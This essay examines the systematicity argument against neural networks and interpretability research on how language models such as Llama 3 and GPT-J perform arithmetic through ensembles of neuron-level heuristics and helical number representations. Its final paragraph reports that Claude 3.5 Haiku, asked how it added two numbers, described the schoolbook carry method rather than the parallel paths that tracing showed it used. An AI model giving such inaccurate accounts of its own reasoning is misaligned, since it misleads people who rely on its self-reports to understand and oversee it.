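# Systematicity as a test of whether language models reason or only combine heuristics

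## The argument that mental abilities come in clusters

In philosophy and cognitive science, a mind has systematicity if its ability to think or understand one thing comes with the ability to think or understand that thing's structural variants. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John" without being taught it separately. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used this observation to argue that the human mind could not be, in its general structure, a neural network.

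A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes a signal on, and training adjusts the weights to make the outputs more accurate. In the 1980s, researchers who proposed such networks as models of the mind were called connectionists. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, are also neural networks. They are far larger than the earlier networks and first learn by predicting the next word of a text, but Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that they keep the same basic design principles.

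Because of that kinship, critics of language models now use Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument to treat systematicity as a test of reasoning. They argue that a model that has only learned many separate tricks will solve some problems of a given form but fail others of the same form, and so does not reason. How much the test can show depends on what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for, which was not, or not mainly, good behaviour.

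### What a phrase book leaves out

The argument starts with language because the point is easiest to see there. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could learn any entry without learning the others. They might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker knows English in this way.

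Vocabulary does not come in clusters. A person can use the word "cat" for years without ever meeting the expression "deciduous conifer". The claim about clusters therefore applies only to how words combine. Likewise, a language model can lack a word or a fact and still be systematic. It fails the test only when it has the pieces and handles them correctly in one arrangement but not in another. A cluster is a set of tasks that share a structure, so a systematic mind should be able to do all of them or none.

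Most psychologists assume that understanding a sentence means having the thought it expresses. If so, anyone who understands both sentences about John and the girl can think both thoughts, so thought, like language, is systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind punctate if it has isolated abilities without the structurally related ones. Such a mind might be able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts, for example. They hold that it is no accident that such minds do not occur, and they extend the claim to animals. A punctate animal would be "aRb sighted but bRa blind", where aRb means that a stands in the relation R to b. A trainer could teach it to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

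Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that whether animals' mental abilities come in clusters is an empirical question, but they bet that they do. They allow exceptions for stimuli with a special place in an animal's life, such as the shape of a predator, which the animal may recognise as a whole without analysing its parts. For people they give hardly any data. One footnote cites evidence that children never distinguish the internal structure of subject noun phrases from that of object noun phrases, and the rest is an appeal to what everybody knows about speakers. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, much of the field found that sufficient, including some of the chief opponents. But Kent Johnson denied that even language is systematic, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, thought the claim needed a careful defence,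 partly because some critics professed not to understand it.

The premise that mental abilities come in clusters assumes less than the premise of an older argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. That argument started from productivity, the capacity to understand indefinitely many sentences. Connectionists could refuse to accept productivity, since nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences, and people get lost in quite short ones such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity can be stated with just two everyday sentences, so it doesn't require assuming an unlimited capacity.

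### How symbols with parts yield both orders

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argues that a mind must have a classical architecture for the ability to think aRb to come with the ability to think bRa. A classical architecture meets two conditions. First, its complex symbols literally contain simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on their arrangement. Second, its operations respond to that arrangement, so a single operation applies to every symbol with the same structure.

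Suppose a system stores "John" and "the girl" as noun phrases and "loves" as a transitive verb, and has one rule: a noun phrase, a transitive verb and a noun phrase, in that order, make a sentence. The rule applies to any noun phrase, so either one can fill either place, which gives four sentences: "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". With n noun phrases and m verbs, the same rule yields n × m × n sentences, so ten of each give a thousand. A system that could form the first sentence but not the second would need an additional rule to exclude the second.

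The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning from sentence to sentence. If "loves" didn't contribute roughly the same thing to both sentences, understanding one wouldn't help with the other. Idioms don't meet this requirement, so a foreigner who knows "kicked" and "bucket" will still misread "he kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Inferences also depend on stable meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" names the same relation in both premises.

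In a simple connectionist machine, one node might stand for the thought aRb and another for bRa. Although the label "aRb" contains an "a", the node itself has no such part. The labels are there for human readers, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs. Having the first node does not make the machine any more likely to have the second.

An obvious repair is to spread each thought over several nodes: one for John-as-subject, one for loves, and one for Mary-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn raise two objections. First, John-as-subject and John-as-object are separate primitives that share only their spelling, so the scheme still doesn't explain why a mind that has one also has the other. Second, the scheme can't represent who does what to whom when the machine holds two facts at once. The six features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" are the same as those for "John loves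 Sally and Bill hates Mary", so the machine is in the same state for both. Richer features, such as being the one who loves Mary, restore the difference, but then the machine needs about as many primitives as the language has sentences.

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, replied with a construction that multiplies a vector for each role (lover, loved) by a vector for whatever fills it, using a tensor product, and then adds up the results. This gives a network of ordinary units something like parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Smolensky still accepted the central point that it takes considerable ingenuity to make a network do what symbolic systems do automatically.

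### From thoughts to inferences

The second claim, the systematicity of inference, is about reasoning: anyone who can draw one inference of a given logical form can draw others of that form. The example in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* is inferring one member of a conjunction from the whole, such as "P" from "P and Q".

A classical machine that infers P from P&Q has a tape on which it writes expressions. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P, whatever P and Q are. The same operation takes A&B to A and (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) to (A or B or C), because it depends only on the position of the main "and". A connectionist machine has a node for A&B, which excites a node for A through a connection. Training builds that connection because the two nodes have often been active together or have received the same feedback. A conjunction with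 three members needs its own node with its own connection, which training may or may not supply.

A machine without structured representations could infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from the same sentence with four people in it, but fail with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that there could be minds that simplify conjunctions with one, three or five members but not with two, four or six, or minds that simplify only premises acquired on Tuesdays. The architecture allows all of these equally. They think nobody has ever met a mind with gaps like these, but a theory without structure gives us reason to expect such gaps and would need a special explanation for their absence.

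In a footnote, they add a qualification that matters for testing machines, which is that inferences of one logical type can differ in complexity. They say it would be neither surprising nor interesting to find a mind that can infer "A" from "A or B" and "not B" but gets lost when the first premise offers five alternatives. This relies on the distinction between competence, what a system can do in principle, and performance, what it does under limits of memory, attention or input. The qualification is reasonable but a little too convenient, since a defender can attribute almost any awkward gap to complexity after seeing the results. Only tests that match the members of a cluster for length and difficulty beforehand prevent this.

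### The dilemma for neural networks

Later writers usually present the challenge as a dilemma. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise it as the claim that networks either fail to capture systematicity or, where they succeed, merely implement a classical architecture. A network implements a classical architecture when it realises it at a lower level, as transistors realise a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do this, but they thought connectionism would then offer only a theory of how the mind's symbols are built from simpler parts, not a theory of the mind itself.

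Their own conclusion is less stark and lists four options for connectionists. They can insist on representations without structure and accept the consequences. They can accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process, which would leave the coherence of reasoning unexplained. They can settle for a theory of implementation. Or they can give up trying to explain cognition in general and claim to explain only some processes, most likely statistical inference. The last option tends to be left out when the argument is presented as a dilemma, which is unfortunate because a language model might reason in some domains and estimate correlations in others.

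Both halves of the argument have met objections. David Chalmers, as Russin and colleagues recount, noticed that the case against networks relies on features that all networks share, including those that implement a classical machine, and makes no exception for them. It therefore implies that even a classical machine is not systematic if it is built from units and connections. This objection seems right, but it defeats only the claim that no network can be systematic. It could still be true that being a network is not enough to make a system systematic. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, objected to the positive half, arguing that the step from "classical architecture best explains systematicity" to "the mind is classical" is an invalid inference to the best explanation. He still granted that connectionists faced an important empirical challenge.

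Researchers can now investigate both horns of this dilemma in language models, because they can look inside them. Millière and Buckner describe transformers (the network design behind current language models) that learned, on a synthetic task, to bind values to variables, using their internal vector space as a kind of addressable memory. Variable binding is a hallmark of symbolic computation. Researchers still dispute whether such a network implements a classical architecture or has learned another kind of structure.

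### Why a complete list explains nothing

A network can get every member of a cluster right and still not meet the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas show this with a language that has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network doesn't have to treat these as built from two names and a relation. It could use all four perfectly by storing them in a lookup table with four entries, which is the simplest way to store them and, for so small a language, may well be the most efficient.

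If every speaker anyone examines has all four sentences, never just two or three, the table doesn't explain why, because a table could just as well have three entries. Analyzing the sentences into a, b and R explains it, because anyone who has the parts and the rule has all four combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that connectionists might simply postulate that all biological networks are systematic. They replied that stipulating this is not enough and that some mechanism must ensure that a network with an aRb node also has a bRa node.

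We can ask three separate questions about a system: whether its behaviour is systematic, what mechanism produces that behaviour, and whether the mechanism explains why the abilities come together. The four-entry table behaves systematically, but its mechanism does not explain why the abilities come together. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on small invented languages and claimed that it answered the challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that even flawless generalisation would have shown only that the network behaved systematically.

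Behaviour still bears on the other two questions, though. Russin and colleagues revive an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a language with ten names and ten predicates, which gives a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised all hundred sentences separately. No test within the language can tell them apart, but they will differ if both are taught a new name, z, in a single sentence, Fz. The speaker who knows the rule will immediately understand Gz and Hz too, while the other will have learned only Fz.

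Evans's test works only if z is new. That is hard to guarantee with language models, because their training text covers almost any conceivable construction. Both members of a pair may already have appeared in that text, and the model may have stored them separately. It also matters how new the combination is. Robert Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity by what the learner has already encountered. A weakly systematic learner can handle a new sentence as long as every word appears in a grammatical position where the learner has seen it before. A strongly systematic learner can handle a word in a position where it has never seen it, and Hadley thought people come closest to this level.

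*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025), the source of this account of Hadley, adds a warning from animal psychology. Experimenters used to show an animal two matching shapes and ask it to pick, from two further pairs, the pair that also matched. They took success as evidence that the animal understood the relation "same". Later work found that some animals were responding to the amount of variety in the display, which they could do without understanding the relation. A test of systematicity can go wrong in the same way. If a task can be solved without structure, we learn nothing about structure when a model passes it, and Vegner and colleagues add that we learn nothing when a model fails it either.

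### Classical systems with gaps

The main objection to the classical explanation of systematicity is that classical architecture does not guarantee it either. Russin and colleagues credit Hadley with the argument that a programmer can write a classical system with gaps in its abilities, so it is too much to demand that systematicity follow necessarily from the architecture.

Goodale and Mascarenhas show that a small change to one rule can make a classical system punctate. Let I(x, y, z) mean that x introduced y to z, and let there be three people, a, b and c. The usual rule allows any of them in any position. Suppose instead that the people are divided into two groups, with a in one and b and c in the other, and that the first position accepts only members of the first group. The system can then represent that a introduced b to c, but not that b introduced a to c. It still meets both of the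 conditions above for being classical, because every symbol in it has parts and every operation respects them.

They reply that classical systems are systematic by default. The rule with gaps is strictly more complicated than the plain one, because someone had to add the division into groups and needed a reason to do so. The plain rule produces the full set of combinations with no extra work, whereas a network needs extra work to produce it. Some defenders of the symbolic view, including Steven Phillips and William Wilson, were dissatisfied with this appeal to defaults. Phillips and Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structure through the mappings between objects, to identify which symbolic theories must be systematic.

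The reply is fair, but it weakens the argument. "By default" means "under the simplest description", and evolution and training need not produce the system that a logician would find simplest to describe. Without the claim of necessity, the two architectures differ only in how much we must add to each before we should expect whole clusters of abilities. A classical system needs little or nothing added, while what a network needs depends on its design and on what its training rewards. Under some conditions, a general rule may be the easiest thing for a network to learn. Clusters would then be the network's default too, but experiments are needed to find out whether this ever happens.

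### The argument against heuristic ensembles

Fodor and Pylyshyn used the machine with one labelled node for each thought to simplify their explanation. Many connectionists of the time already spread each representation over many units, as language models do, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this made no difference to their argument. The modern suspicion is that language models run on heuristics, which are simple learned rules that each respond to a limited pattern in the input and favour certain answers. One heuristic might favour subtraction whenever a word problem contains "left". When many heuristics respond to the same input and their separate contributions add up to an answer, they form a heuristic ensemble, or "bag of heuristics".

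*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, describes a basic deep network as trained to have a large set of dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. Such a network does content-specific computation, in which the transition from input to output depends on what the input is about. By contrast, the tape machine that turns P&Q into P applies its rule whatever P and Q are about. According to Shea, human conceptual reasoning draws on both styles, which have complementary strengths and weaknesses. So finding content-specific computation in a model would not settle whether the model reasons, because the model might also do the other kind.

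Millière and Buckner report that sceptics about language models point to cases in which superficial changes to a task make performance collapse, and infer that the apparent ability was just familiarity with the task. The full argument, including the ensemble of heuristics, has five steps.

1. In a mind that reasons, abilities cluster: whoever can draw one inference of a given form can draw the others. (Empirical, if it is a claim about people. If it only lays down what "reasoning" shall mean, no experiment bears on it.)
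2. A language model is a heuristic ensemble, and an ensemble supports each item separately, through whichever heuristics happen to respond to it. (Empirical: someone has to look inside the model.)
3. So a language model should leave gaps in its clusters. (An inference from step 2, with the help of an assumption about how thoroughly training covered each cluster.)
4. Tests of language models find such gaps. (Empirical.)
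5. So language models do not reason. (The conclusion.)

The conclusion follows from only part of this argument. If reasoners have whole clusters and the models have gaps, then the models do not reason, whatever is inside them. The steps about heuristics explain why there are gaps and predict more of them in places nobody has looked. These steps are also the weakest part of the argument as it stands. A heuristic ensemble need not leave gaps. If training has supplied enough overlapping rules to cover every member of a finite cluster, the ensemble will do as well as the four-entry table does on its four sentences. Step 2 implies only that nothing in the ensemble ensures completeness. Finding gaps also does not prove that heuristics caused them.

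Step 4 has its own difficulty, because a model that fails one member of a cluster may either lack the structure or have it and be unable to use it on that occasion. Vegner and colleagues compare the second case to a child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted or bored to show it. They think only examining the internal mechanism can tell the two cases apart. That may be too pessimistic, since patient testing of the model's behavior can help distinguish them.

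### Three systems with the same score

Suppose an examiner writes 100 matched pairs of problems. The two problems in a pair have the same structure and difficulty, as aRb and bRa do, so a systematic mind should solve both or neither. Three systems take the test, and each solves 90% of the 200 problems.

System A has every ability in the cluster. Each time it is given an item, it has an independent 10% chance of a slip, which is an occasional failure on a task it can usually do. Its chance of getting both members of a pair right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so out of 100 pairs it should get both right in about 81, exactly one right in about 18, and neither right in about one.

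System B has item-specific gaps and never slips. It consistently fails single members of a cluster whose other members it has mastered. It lacks 20 of the 200 items, scattered at random over the pairs. Like A, it therefore gets both items right in about 81 pairs, one item right in 18, and neither right in one.

System C never slips either, and lacks 10 pairs entirely. It gets both members right in 90 pairs and neither in the other 10.

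| System | Both right | One right | Neither right | A single item over ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole cluster, with slips | 81 | 18 | 1 | right about 9 times |
| B: item-specific gaps | 81 | 18 | 1 | right 10 times or never |
| C: whole pairs missing | 90 | 0 | 10 | right 10 times or never |

All three systems score 90%, so the score carries no information about systematicity. Counting the pairs in which a system gets only one member right helps identify C, which has no such pairs. C gets many items wrong, but it always misses both members of a pair, which is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The count does not separate A from B, the two systems that matter most for the argument because A is a reasoner with lapses and B is a punctate mind. Their results look the same after a single run, and no statistical refinement will distinguish them.

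A second run is nearly enough to tell slips from gaps. Of the 20 or so items that A missed the first time, it should miss only about two again, whereas B will miss the same 20. Ten runs leave little doubt, because A will answer a typical item correctly about nine times, while B will answer it correctly every time or never. Most published scores use one answer per item or an average over several, so they can't be used to distinguish slips from gaps.

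Real models will be less clear-cut than this. An item that a model gets right six times in ten is neither a slip nor a clean gap, and a model could well have both slips and gaps. If one member of a pair is longer or harder than the other, A will slip on it more often and look more like B. The complexity hedge from the conjunction example therefore applies to test design as well, and the members of each pair need to be matched in length and difficulty.

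When a language model is set to choose its most probable next word every time, it tends to give the same answer to the same wording. An error caused by an accident of phrasing will then recur on every repeat and look like a gap in the cluster. The repeats should therefore also vary features that have no bearing on the answer, such as the names of the people in the problem. If the model fails on the form "the girl loves John" whoever the two people are, the cluster has a gap. A failure that recurs only with one particular name points to content-specific computation, where the model's answer depends on who the problem is about when it should depend on the form alone. Slips will follow neither the form nor the name. To tell name-bound failures from slips, the examiner needs several names and several runs with each, with enough randomness in the model's choice of words that a slip may not recur.

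## How Llama 3 adds and subtracts with many small rules

Arithmetic suits a test of systematicity because an examiner can list every problem in a cluster of related ones. The whole numbers from 0 to 300 give 301 × 301 = 90,601 sums, and anyone who can work out 226 + 68 should also be able to work out 68 + 226. The argument that language models only combine heuristics also depends on finding a collection of heuristics inside a model, and some of the clearest evidence of one comes from arithmetic.

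In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68, and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". Two were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, which Meta released in 2024. The other two, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are older and much worse at arithmetic. None had extra arithmetic training for the study.

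Each problem consisted of four tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text): the first number, the operation, the second number and an equals sign. The researchers used only problems whose answers also fit into one token, which in Llama 3 means whole numbers up to 1,000. The model therefore has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step, without writing out any intermediate work. The findings don't cover what a model can do when it works through a sum in writing.

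### Finding the parts that do the arithmetic

In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and then a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Most of these heads and neurons are not involved in subtraction, so the first step was to find the ones that are.

The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's activity in one run with activity from another. They ran one problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored the activity of every component. Then they ran another, 226 − 68, and replaced a single component's activity with its stored activity from 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 falls or the probability of 38 rises, that component carries information that the answer depends on. They measured the effect as the average of these two changes, each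 taken as a proportion. They did this for each attention head and each MLP, using 100 problems for each of the four operations.

Very few attention heads mattered, but most of the MLPs did. Together these components form a circuit, the subset of a network's components that causes its behaviour on a given task. To check that they had found enough of the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues ablated every other component by fixing it at its average activity over all the arithmetic problems. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness, on a scale where 0 is the result with every component ablated and 1 is the result of the intact model. The circuit in Llama3-8B, the smaller Llama, scored 0.96 on average. Multiplication scored lowest, at 0.90, and needed 20 attention heads, while the other operations needed six.

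This figure is based on the score the model gives the right answer divided by the highest score it gives any answer, so it doesn't measure accuracy. If the right answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25, the ratio is 0.96 even though the model is wrong. The researchers also searched for the circuit using only problems the model gets right. That is sensible for finding a mechanism, but it leaves out the failures, which are the focus of a test of systematicity. They later studied the failures with a smaller sample.

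### How several rules single out 158

In Llama3-8B, the first MLP adds information about the numerical properties of each number separately. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operation and the second number to the position of the equals sign. Blocking earlier heads from passing anything to the positions of these three tokens did not change performance, so each of the three heads carries only information about its own token. A simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the network's activity succeeds only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

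From layer 16 the MLP neurons produce the answer. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a is how active a neuron is on this problem, and v is a fixed list of numbers (a vector) that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to a. For many neurons, v raises the scores of particular answers. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for instance, is a heuristic in the sense used here because it is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

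Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into a few kinds. A range rule responds when a number or the result lies in some interval. A remainder rule might respond to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and a digit rule to numbers with a certain digit in a certain place. Other neurons respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction they make the answer 0 more likely. Some neurons for division raise the likelihood of a handful of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. Some rules look at only one of the two numbers, and these often pass on properties for later layers to use rather than directly making any answer more likely.

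No single rule comes close to determining the answer, but several together can, as in this simplified example with four rules worth one point each. The first is the range rule just described. The other three are of kinds the researchers found, with values that fit this problem.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
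| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules, but it leads by a single point. If the range rule fails, 158 ties with 258, and if the rule for even numbers fails, it ties with 153. The real network has thousands of rules with graded strengths, so the right answer leads by a much larger margin on most problems. Its errors should still be of this type, where the right answer has some support but not enough to win.

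If we lay out all the subtraction problems on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other, the problems with results between 150 and 180 form a diagonal band. A neuron that is active in this band has to combine both numbers, so its rule already includes a rough subtraction. This is how it can respond to the result before the network has finished subtracting. Calling these rules "heuristics" obscures this a little, because the neurons don't respond to accidental features of a problem, unlike a rule that favours subtraction whenever the word "left" appears.

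### What happens when rules are missing

In each of the later layers, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, to work. This comes to 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation do not matter for the others. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one kind of rule.

The procedure was fairly lenient. To match a rule that covers k problems, a neuron needed only 60% of the k problems on which it had its strongest effect to be covered by the rule. With numbers up to 300, the range rule from 150 to 180 covers 4,216 subtractions, so a neuron could match it even if the rule didn't cover 1,686 of the neuron's 4,216 strongest problems. The researchers set the 60% threshold by judging the false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that they used kinds of rule that people find easy to recognise.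 The 91% therefore shows that most of the neurons have a recognisable tendency, but not that each follows a rule exactly.

Ablation gives better evidence because it tests whether the rules affect the model's answers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. One would expect a partial drop like this from an ensemble, since other rules still support the right answer. Accuracy fell less on problems the heuristic does not cover. In a second experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to a single problem and switched off the neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

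Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so the researchers could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. The rules in the final model appeared gradually. From the first copy that was good at arithmetic onwards, they accounted for an average of 79% of the ensemble's contribution at each stage.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. The problems it gets wrong had more applicable neurons on average, although the researchers had suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply. Those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer, but the comparison did not include the support for the wrong answer that the model chose. Still, the results count against the simplest picture of a punctate mind, in which the model fails on items for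 which it happened to learn no rule in training.

### Does a + b come with b + a?

Nikankin and colleagues report accuracy only for each operation as a whole, with both numbers between 0 and 300.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

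(The older models look good at division because they drop the remainder, and half of the division problems then have the answer 0.)

At 97% accuracy, Llama3-8B misses about 2,700 of the 90,601 sums. The grid contains 45,150 pairs of sums that differ only in order, such as 226 + 68 and 68 + 226. If the misses fall at random, the model should get exactly one order right in about 2,600 pairs and both wrong in about 40. If it always gets both orders right or both wrong, it should get both wrong in about 1,350 pairs. Counting the pairs would easily distinguish these possibilities, but nobody seems to have published the count for the models whose neurons Nikankin and colleagues mapped.

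Studies of other models give some evidence on whether order matters when models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were good at ordinary addition gave different answers to A + B and B + A. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes a model that produces its own training examples. Its developers had it solve each sum in both orders and kept only the answers that agreed, which lowered the error rate. This can work only if some errors occur in just one order or differ between the two. But neither result shows whether the mismatches are slips or gaps specific to particular sums. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers trained models on sums of invented symbols and tested them on six-symbol sums in many orders. The models learned that order does not matter once the training set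 was large enough.

The best evidence on whether errors cluster among nearby sums comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The older models did much better here than in the table above, but the range of numbers and the wording of the prompt were different. All three models made more errors when the numbers were large, so a model that fails on one large sum is more likely to fail on its neighbours. This is only a tendency, and it doesn't rule out isolated errors.

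Nikankin and colleagues show four randomly chosen neurons from the addition circuit of Llama3-8B, three of which respond the same way to the mirrored pairs a + b and b + a. Two of these respond to the result, which is the same in either order. One responds to results around 250 and the other to results with 6 as the tens digit. The third responds when either number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5. The fourth is slightly lopsided because it matches small numbers in either place but has an extra match, for numbers up to 50, in the first place only. Four neurons out of 3,200 are weak evidence, but they suggest that the circuit mostly treats the two orders alike.

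### How overlapping rules can cover the whole grid

A lookup table for sums up to 300 + 300 would need 90,601 entries, and any of them could be missing without affecting the rest. In a heuristic ensemble, by contrast, each rule applies to thousands of problems. The range rule that supports 226 − 68 also supports 227 − 69 and 4,214 other subtractions, if it works as it should. For an ensemble to solve all the neighbours of 226 − 68 but not 226 − 68 itself, training would have to add something that suppresses the answer 158 for just that pair of numbers.

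This is close to the argument that classical systems are systematic by default, because a gap in their abilities would require an extra rule, and that rule would need a reason. The argument seems to apply to overlapping rules too, though less strongly. The model's actual neurons miss many of the problems that their rules should cover. Where several misses coincide, a wrong answer can get more support than the right one, even though no special rule excludes the right one. I expect such a set of rules to do well across whole regions of problems and to have scattered gaps in regions where support for the right answer is weak.

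In 2001, the philosopher Robert Cummins and colleagues argued more generally that systematicity can come from the domain a mind has mastered, and need not come from language-like symbols inside the mind. Anyone who can see a cup to the left of a plate can also see the plate to the left of the cup. Both arrangements are part of the structure of space, so any system that represents spatial layouts well will cover both, whatever form its representations take. Applied to arithmetic, the argument would be that a + b equals b + a because of how numbers work, so a learner rewarded for right answers across the grid will end up treating the two orders alike just by answering correctly.

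I find this a persuasive explanation of why systematic behaviour doesn't prove a classical architecture. It explains less about why the abilities occur together, because it assumes the learner has mastered the domain. Pythia-6.9B learned from text about the same numbers, but it gets 30% of the sums and 4% of the subtractions right, so the structure of arithmetic was not enough for it to master either operation. Whether a learner picks up the structure also depends on its size, its training text and how much it already gains from a partial solution.

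Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, also seems to combine many small rules. Early results seemed to show a single coherent model of the game, because researchers could read the state of the board off the network's internal activity, and when they altered the activity for one square, its next moves became legal for the altered board. Millière and Buckner report that later work found a large collection of local rules, some of them conflicting, whose contributions add up to a statistically reliable prediction. A network can therefore behave in an orderly way in a domain with strict, simple rules without containing an equally orderly set of rules.

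### Addition as rotation

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's rival account of addition, the many rules have a common source. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number a by a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The fit uses nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and a sine of 2πa/T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle works like a dial with T positions. The ten-position dial reads 6 for 36 and 9 for 59, while the hundred-position dial reads 36 and 59.

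To add the numbers, the network turns each of the first number's dials by the amount shown on the second number's matching dial. On the ten-position dial, turning 9 places from 6 gives 5, and on the hundred-position dial, turning 59 places from 36 gives 95. The straight component can then distinguish 95 from 195. Other researchers had already described this "Clock" method in small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J carry the dials for both numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert them into an answer.

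They tested this by replacing the network's activity with values from the fitted helix, which preserved most of the activity's effect on the answer. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order did not preserve that effect. Removing the helix from the network's activity did about as much harm as removing all the activity that represents the number.

If the account is right, it would explain why a + b comes with b + a. The mathematical identity behind a rotation is

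cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and swapping a and b changes nothing on the right-hand side. But Kantamneni and Tegmark were unable to find this multiplication in the network, so how it gets from two helices to the third remains a guess. The numbers may also reach it by separate routes. In Llama3-8B, one attention head copies the first number and a different head copies the second, and if one route is less reliable than the other, the two orders could come apart before any rotation takes place.

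The errors of GPT-J fit the rotation account fairly well. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final step, where many neurons raise the scores of answers at intervals of 10, so 85 and 105 also score fairly high when the answer is 95. Because all sums share this step, a weakness in it should not make the model fail on one sum while it solves very similar ones.

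The two accounts conflict less than they appear to from their titles. A neuron that takes its input from the five-position dial will look like a remainder rule for division by 5, and one that takes it from the straight component will look like a range rule. The bag of heuristics could therefore be partly a neuron-by-neuron description of a network that works with dials. The dials probably don't explain all of it, because the remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues found include division by 3, 7 and 13, which none of the four dials supplies directly. The dials for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the older models, which led Kantamneni and Tegmark to allow that the Clock may be one method in an ensemble. *Close enough?* (2026) mentions a third account, in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, including some models that store a three-digit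 number as one token.

### The same rules in other contexts

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

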